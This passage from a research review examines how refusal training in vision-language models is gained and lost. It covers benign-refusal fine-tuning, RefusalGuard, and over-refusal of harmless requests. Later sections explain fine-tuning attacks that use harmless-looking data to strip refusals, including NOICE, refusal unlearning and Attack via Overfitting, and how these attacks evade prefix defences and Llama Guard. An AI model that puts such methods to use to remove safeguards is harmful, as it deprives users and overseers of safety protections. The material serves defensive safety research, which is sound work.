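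Each picture appears once with a refusal and once with an answer, so a model cannot tell from the picture alone which is right. On SIUO, the share of safe replies rose from 13.2% to 73.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 26.3% to 69.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models refused 6.3% and 7.0% of VLGuard's harmless requests, respectively, up from 0.2%. Pragma-VL, a much larger project, uses reinforcement learning and about 123,000 annotated items. The researchers' scaled-down reproduction of it with the Qwen model gave 61.1% safe replies on SIUO and refused 42.3% of the harmless requests.

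Qwen3-VL-32B both wrote the training answers and judged the replies, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. The opening words of the dangerous and harmless questions might also differ, and the study did not test the rewordings from *Safety Mirage*. Still, LLaVA-1.5-7B's gain of 60 points from so few examples suggests that even an old model can learn to respond to many of these combinations when the training examples require it.

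### Why a habit of refusing does not supply the judgement

Benign-refusal fine-tuning can make a model more willing to refuse, but its examples contain nothing about how a picture changes the meaning of a question. A formula from *Compositional Unalignment* helps to show why this matters. It treats the tendency to refuse as a sum:

$$R = R_0 + \tau + \rho + \xi$$

$R_0$ is the model's general tendency to refuse, $\tau$ is what the picture adds, $\rho$ is what the question adds, and $\xi$ is what only their combination adds. The model refuses when $R$ is above zero. As an invented example, suppose $R_0$ is −5 before fine-tuning and −3 afterward, and any danger the model notices adds 4.

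| Prompt | $R$ before | $R$ after | Reply after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless picture and question | −5 | −3 | Answer |
| Harmful words in the picture, $\tau = 4$ | −1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Dangerous combination that the model notices, $\xi = 4$ | −1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Dangerous combination that the model misses, $\xi = 0$ | −5 | −3 | Answer |

If the model fails to detect that a prompt is harmful, it treats the prompt exactly like a harmless one. It would refuse such a prompt only if $R_0$, its general tendency to refuse, rose above zero, and then it would refuse every prompt. Raising $R_0$ therefore helps only with prompts that the model already detects as harmful but still answers.

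It is unclear how many dangers LLaVA-1.5 notices. When Hu and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt for 500 image-text pairs from VLSBench, without any training, the 7B model's safe replies rose from 6.6% to 44.5%. The model may have noticed many dangers that it normally ignores, or it may have added warnings regardless of the picture, which the test could not detect. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the model makes much use of pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly judged a harmless image-text pair unsafe, apparently because it relied on words such as "kill" and largely ignored the image.

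Even a model that recognises the danger may not refuse. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on the paired examples, *Compositional Unalignment* found directions in its activations that separated dangerous combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly. Removing the most accurate directions lowered the rate of safe replies by only 2.5 to 7.5 points, less than removing random directions did, so the directions that best identify danger are not necessarily the ones that make the model refuse. Altering the activations, without retraining, could also remove most of the safety gained from training.

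A fair test of fine-tuning on refusals to harmless prompts would use each question twice, once with a picture that makes it dangerous and once with a picture that does not. MSSBench, one of the benchmarks that Hu and colleagues compare with their own, has this design. If the fine-tuning only raises the general tendency to refuse, refusals should increase by about the same amount for both kinds of picture. A larger increase for the dangerous ones would mean that the model could already detect those dangers before the fine-tuning.

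## Does the protection survive further fine-tuning?

Most of the attacks discussed so far are prompts sent to a finished model, but a customer or an attacker may also train the model further. Published tests of benign-refusal models after further fine-tuning are hard to find, so the evidence here comes from models that learned to refuse in other ways. That evidence gives some reason to worry, because several deliberate attacks exploit a model's habit of refusing in the same few words, and benign-refusal fine-tuning also teaches that habit.

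### Losing refusals by accident

Asif and Amiri used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data, with separate runs for school mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. Afterward, the model answered between 33% and 39.5% of the harmful requests in three test sets. That is far more damage than Wang, Hu and colleagues saw after their short LoRA run on Alpaca, so the details of the training matter.

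To find out what goes wrong, Asif and Amiri tracked the model's activations during training. They used a small group of directions that together control refusal, instead of the single refusal direction described earlier. In one run of standard fine-tuning, the activations for harmful prompts moved away from these directions, and a measure of their alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63. The directions themselves also shifted, and attack success rose from 7% to 41%.

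Their method, RefusalGuard, tries to prevent these changes. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. For an edit $\delta$, the loss is, in simplified form:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P\delta \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the new task, $P$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the refusal direction is horizontal. An edit of (0.5, 2) then has a penalty of 0.25$\lambda$, while (0, 2) has none. The model can therefore learn the new task without penalty through edits in other directions.

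The next table gives results for the Llama model. The ranges cover the three sets of harmful requests.

| Harmless training data | Harmful requests answered, plain LoRA (%) | Harmful requests answered, RefusalGuard (%) | Task accuracy, plain LoRA (%) | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39 | 3.5–5.0 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Medical questions | 33–38 | 4.0–5.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
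| General instructions | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by about two points. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, it lowered mathematics accuracy by nearly four points and reduced attack success from 39–46% to 5–7%.

Most of the protection seems to come from the penalty itself. When Asif and Amiri learned the same kind of edits without it, attack success was 41%. With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, attack success was 12%, and the task score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. A stronger penalty lowered attack success to 7% but also lowered the task score to 0.749.

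RefusalGuard looks much less effective on another measure in the same results. After mathematics training with RefusalGuard, the Llama model's attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.5%, yet 24% of its replies received the maximum or a near-maximum grade for harmfulness. The mean grade of 2.00 out of 5 is consistent with the 24% figure, since the mean would be 1.96 if 24% of replies scored 5 and the rest scored 1. The refusal rate and the attack success rate always add up to 100%, so the attack success rate may only count replies that do not refuse. In that case, many replies might refuse and then help anyway, or the judge might have graded badly. Measured by harmfulness grades, RefusalGuard reduced very harmful replies from 42% to 24%, a far smaller improvement than the one in attack success rate.

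### Repairing a model with harmless data

If training has damaged a model, a developer might hope to repair it by training it further on harmless data. Gulati and Raval (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small multimodal model from Google, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They first damaged the model by training it on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. Then they asked it ordinary questions about everyday pictures. Another model graded the replies for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three replies to each question. The damage raised the mean score from 1.37 to 70.71.

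Training the damaged model on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score to 40.79, so more than half of the damage remained. Correcting the activations directly, without retraining, worked less well; its best score was 50.36.

This is only a loose parallel to accidental loss. The first round of training used harmful data, and the score measures bias and hostility in answers to ordinary questions, not whether the model refuses harmful ones. But it suggests that harmless data are an unreliable way to repair a model when the developer does not know what caused the damage.

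The study also shows why developers should test a multimodal model with pictures after every round of fine-tuning. The same damaged model scored only 41.19 on questions without pictures. With a smaller LoRA correction, the scores were 39.12 with pictures and 1.19 without, so a text-only check would have found almost nothing wrong. (The paper gives exactly the same 39.12 for a different run, in which only a tenth of the data were harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

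### How harmless answers can overturn refusals

If a model would refuse a harmless prompt, fine-tuning it on a normal answer to that prompt trains it to answer instead of refusing. Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that harmful fine-tuning trains the same change and differs only in the prompts used. They call it "safety offset learning" when a model learns this change on harmless prompts and then applies it to harmful ones too.

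They argue that two conditions must both hold. The model must strongly tend to refuse the training prompts, or there is little to overturn. There must also be no shortcut, meaning a superficial feature that lets the model fit the new answers without becoming less likely to refuse in general. For example, if every refused prompt had the same odd ending, the model could learn to ignore that ending and still refuse harmful requests.

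Their first experiment varied the two conditions separately. They added alarming words to harmless instructions, either in a fixed place or scattered throughout, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse many of them. They then trained the model on the original, normal answers. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of training prompts the model refused before training. The second is its attack success rate on AdvBench after training, measured by string matching.

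| Position of the added words | Fewest words | More words | Most words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the beginning | 100 / 13 | 81 / 9 | 100 / 17 |
| Always at the end | 72 / 9 | 64 / 6 | 94 / 5 |
| Scattered | 33 / 11 | 43 / 32 | 91 / 69 |

The right-hand column has the clearest comparison. The model initially refused 94% of the prompts with words at the end and 91% of those with scattered words, so there were about as many refusals to overturn in both cases. Yet attack success was 5% with words at the end and 69% with scattered words. Across all nine cells, the initial refusal rate had almost no relation to the later damage (rank correlation 0.10). Among the scattered versions alone, more refusals went with more damage.

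Wang, Hu and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their conclusions rely on the differences being large. Scattered words also make an instruction harder to read, so position may not be the only thing that changed. In a similar experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the damage from words at the end appeared early and then largely disappeared as training continued. The damage from scattered words also shrank but remained the largest.

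In the main experiment, they reworded whole instructions so that the model became more likely to refuse and no fixed feature gave the change away. The section on how refusals are lost gave the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other two models behaved similarly:

| Training data | Mean harmfulness, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mean harmfulness, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca data | 1.04 | 1.00 |
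| Reworded harmless data | 2.56 | 2.08 |
| Explicitly harmful data | 4.74 | 4.59 |

The reworded data did much less damage than harmful data, but far more than ordinary data. Rewording alone does not explain the damage, because in a longer run on the Llama-3.2 model, simple paraphrases led to an attack success rate of 16%, compared with 94% for prompts reworded to draw refusals. Everyday use would not have revealed the problem, since the damaged Llama-3.1 model refused 3.5% of new harmless instructions, almost the same as the 3.0% before training.

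### More refusals to overturn, more damage

In a further experiment, Wang, Hu and colleagues varied only how strongly the model tended to refuse. They wrote four versions of each of 100 harmless instructions, all with the same target answer. They measured the tendency to refuse by the average loss per token on a fixed refusal sentence. A lower loss means the model gives the sentence a higher probability: a loss of 1.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 30% per token, and a loss of 0.26 to about 77%.

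| Refusal loss before training | Training prompts refused before training (%) | Mean harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6 | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18 | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49 | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88 | 2.03 |

Training on the original instructions gave a score of 1.00. Harmfulness rose with each increase in the refusal rate, as the theory predicts, but not in proportion. The largest jump came between 6% and 18%, so even a fairly low rate of mistaken refusals might be a problem. Each level was run only once, so the exact shape of the increase is uncertain.

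Mixing in ordinary data sometimes lowered attack success sharply and sometimes hardly at all. When Wang, Hu and colleagues replaced half of the 1,000 reworded examples with ordinary Alpaca data, attack success on the Llama-3.2 model fell from 94% to 15%. It fell to 30% when they replaced three in ten examples, and to 72% when they replaced one in ten. When they instead kept all 1,000 reworded examples and added other data, attack success was 86% with 1,000 dialogue summaries, 96% with 2,000 summaries and 81% with 1,000 mathematics problems. Only adding 2,000 mathematics problems made a large difference, lowering it to 56%.

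So mixtures that were half reworded data gave attack success rates of either about 15% or more than 80%. The mixtures with the higher rates had twice as many reworded examples, which may fully explain the difference. But the ordinary data also differed. Alpaca has the same kind of everyday instructions as the reworded prompts, while summaries and mathematics problems look quite different, so they may do less to limit what the model learns from the reworded prompts. The attack success rates somewhat exaggerate the danger. Mean harmfulness in these mixtures was between 1.53 and 2.43, so many of the replies must have given little harmful help even though they didn't refuse.

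Wang, Hu and colleagues also compared the changes to the weights. Over all the weights they examined, the reworded data and ordinary data changed the model in broadly similar directions (cosine similarity 0.62). In the 5% of weights where the two changes differed most, the changes from reworded data were slightly more similar to those from harmful data than the changes from ordinary data were (0.13 against 0.04 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 against 0.20 for another). These differences are small and come from a specially selected part of the model, so they support the theory only weakly.

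### Three attacks that use harmless data

Some researchers have designed harmless-looking training data specifically to remove refusals. Their attacks break different links that a model learns during safety training.

The NOICE attack breaks the link between refusing and withholding help. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, explain it by separating harmful replies into those that open with a refusal and those that do not:

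$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{refusal})\,P(\text{refusal}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no refusal})\,P(\text{no refusal})$$

All of these probabilities are for harmful prompts. Most earlier attacks with harmless data make the model less likely to open with a refusal. NOICE keeps the opening refusal and makes a harmful answer more likely to follow it. The table shows what Kazdan and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

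| Training | Replies that open with a refusal (%) | Harmful after a refusal (%) | Harmful after another opening (%) | Harmful overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 90.67 | 3.67 | 87 | 8.7 |
| An attack that suppresses the refusal | 13 | 3 | 86.3 | 56 |
| NOICE | 85.67 | 65 | 87.3 | 56 |
| Explicitly harmful data | 3.7 | 78 | 97.3 | 96 |

The released model was safe almost entirely because its replies opened with refusals. When a reply opened any other way, it was harmful 87% of the time. After NOICE, the model still opened with a refusal nearly as often, but it often went on to give a harmful answer. GPT-4o judged 56% of the replies harmful, while a program that searches for refusal phrases would have put the attack success rate at 14% or less.

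The formula gives about 68% for NOICE instead of 56%. Kazdan and colleagues measured the probabilities after each opening by forcing the model to begin with it, and a forced opening may not have the same effect as one the model produces itself.

Because of this difference, defences that control how a reply begins work better against attacks that suppress refusals than against NOICE. Kazdan and colleagues tried having the original, safe model write the first few words of each reply, and separately tried forcing a refusal at the start of every reply to a harmful prompt. Both defences reduced the success rates of attacks that suppress refusals to roughly those of the released models. NOICE still succeeded 29% to 60% of the time against the first defence and 29% to 74% against the second, depending on the model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forcing a refusal raised NOICE's success rate from 56% to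 65%. NOICE got past Llama Guard, which checked the whole reply, 31% to 47% of the time. It also succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude 3 Haiku.

A safe model that has begun to refuse normally finishes refusing. The fine-tuning attack in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains it to stop doing so. On AdvBench, the attack cut the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that a classifier judged safe from 94.42% to 33.65%. Training on the same harmless data without the attack left it at 88.46%, so ordinary damage from fine-tuning explains only a little of the fall. Replacing the refusal openings with meaningless ones did not have a comparable effect. Putting similar examples in a prompt had no effect, which suggests that the attack depends on changing the weights. Some of the 16 models tested also became worse at ordinary tasks,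 though usually by less than their safety fell.

*Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) describes an attack on the link between harm and refusal. The attack first makes a model refuse all prompts, harmful or harmless, in the same words. Training on normal answers then removes that refusal for both kinds of prompt. On Llama-2-7b, the attack succeeded 92.57% of the time, compared with 4.42% without the first stage. Average success across ten models was 94.84%, close to the 97.25% for training on explicitly harmful data. A defence that discourages changes to the first few words of a reply made almost no difference, and attack success was still 92.11%. Protective instructions in the prompt helped slightly, but attack success stayed above 80%.

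### Are uniform refusals easier to remove?

The results of Xie and colleagues raise a concern about benign-refusal fine-tuning. A developer who uses the method trains a model to refuse harmless prompts in one fixed sentence, which resembles the first half of the attack. A customer who later fine-tunes the model on normal answers then carries out something like the second half, without meaning any harm.

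Xie and colleagues attribute their results to overfitting. When a model has memorised one refusal, small changes to its weights can make it stop giving that refusal. Training on normal answers to harmless questions then changes the weights in a similar way to training on harmful answers to harmful ones, because both move the model away from the same refusal. To test this, they trained six versions of Llama-2-7b on answers that ranged from nearly identical to varied. The more uniform the answers had been, the longer the gradients for harmless and harmful data stayed similar during later training. This comparison did not measure how many harmful requests each version went on to answer.

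*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports a similar result for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters. Training on refusals with repetitive openings concentrated what the model learned in a few directions in its activations. More varied openings spread it over more directions, which made refusals harder to remove by deleting directions. Deleting a direction is not the same as further fine-tuning, and the model is very small, but varying the openings is a simple precaution developers could try.

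Guo, Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They assume that once a reply has opened with a refusal $r$, the model's activation is a mixture of two parts:

$$h(x, r) = \rho\,h_{\text{refusal}}(r) + (1-\rho)\,h_{\text{prompt}}(x)$$

If $\rho$ is 1, the refusal continues in the same way whatever the prompt $x$ is. They show that when training on harmless prompts changes these activations, the changes for harmful and harmless prompts differ by at most $K(1-\rho)$. This limit shrinks as the fixed refusal gets stronger, so a change learned on harmless prompts should carry over more completely to harmful ones. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and $K$ depends on the size of the gradients, which can vary with the opening. The result helps explain why the attack works, but it doesn't prove that a more rigid refusal is always easier to remove.

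Ordinary data may not help much with this weakness. In benign-refusal fine-tuning, almost none of the ordinary answers begin with the refusal sentence, so nothing teaches the model to use the prompt once it has started that sentence. But Wang, Guan and colleagues left the end of the refusal open, and their LLaVA models then gave reasons that matched the picture. The prompt therefore still had some influence after the refusal, so $\rho$ must have been below 1.

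But the open end does not strengthen the link between refusing and withholding help, which NOICE breaks. One could measure the strength of that link without retraining by forcing a benign-refusal model to begin with its refusal sentence and having a judge read what follows.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the results of Xie and colleagues apply here. Their first stage included no ordinary data and produced a model that refused everything. The benign-refusal version of LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered nearly all questions like those in its ordinary data, so further training on such questions would overturn few refusals. Its refusal examples were also all about medical images, and later training could in principle remove those refusals without affecting its others.

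Varied refusals might not be a complete solution. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training text models to refuse, including one that teaches the model to reason about safety first. The training method affected how refusal worked inside the model, but none of the three avoided concentrating refusal in a few fragile parts while also preserving the model's abilities and letting developers correct its behaviour with small edits.

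### What a customer's data might do

The theory of Wang, Hu and colleagues suggests that the danger depends on which questions the customer's data answer. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a benign-refusal model to answer questions about scans. If the model refuses most such questions, as its training would suggest, fine-tuning has to overturn many refusals, so the first condition for damage holds. But medical images are easy to recognise, so the model could learn to answer questions about them and keep its other refusals, much as the text model learned to ignore alarming words in a fixed place.

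Training the model to describe many kinds of pictures might weaken the protection more, even though it would teach the model to answer fewer questions that it had refused. The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 models refused 12% to 14% of the MMInstruct questions, which may have no single feature that the model could use as a shortcut. In the text experiment with four levels of refusal, harmfulness rose most between refusal rates of 6% and 18%. The comparison is rough because that experiment used deliberately reworded prompts without pictures, but it suggests that over-refusal could make the protection less durable as well as making the model less useful.

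RefusalGuard might limit the damage, but its penalty discourages changes along the refusal directions, and the hospital needs to change how the model refuses medical questions. The person doing the fine-tuning also has to choose to use RefusalGuard, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights.

The amount of later training matters too. Wang, Guan and colleagues mixed benign refusals into the data throughout visual instruction tuning, and the refusals still stopped almost none of the FigStep attacks. Refusals that the model learned only beforehand would probably not survive that much ordinary data either. A typical customer's fine-tuning is far shorter than visual instruction tuning, but the training that added the refusals was also far shorter.
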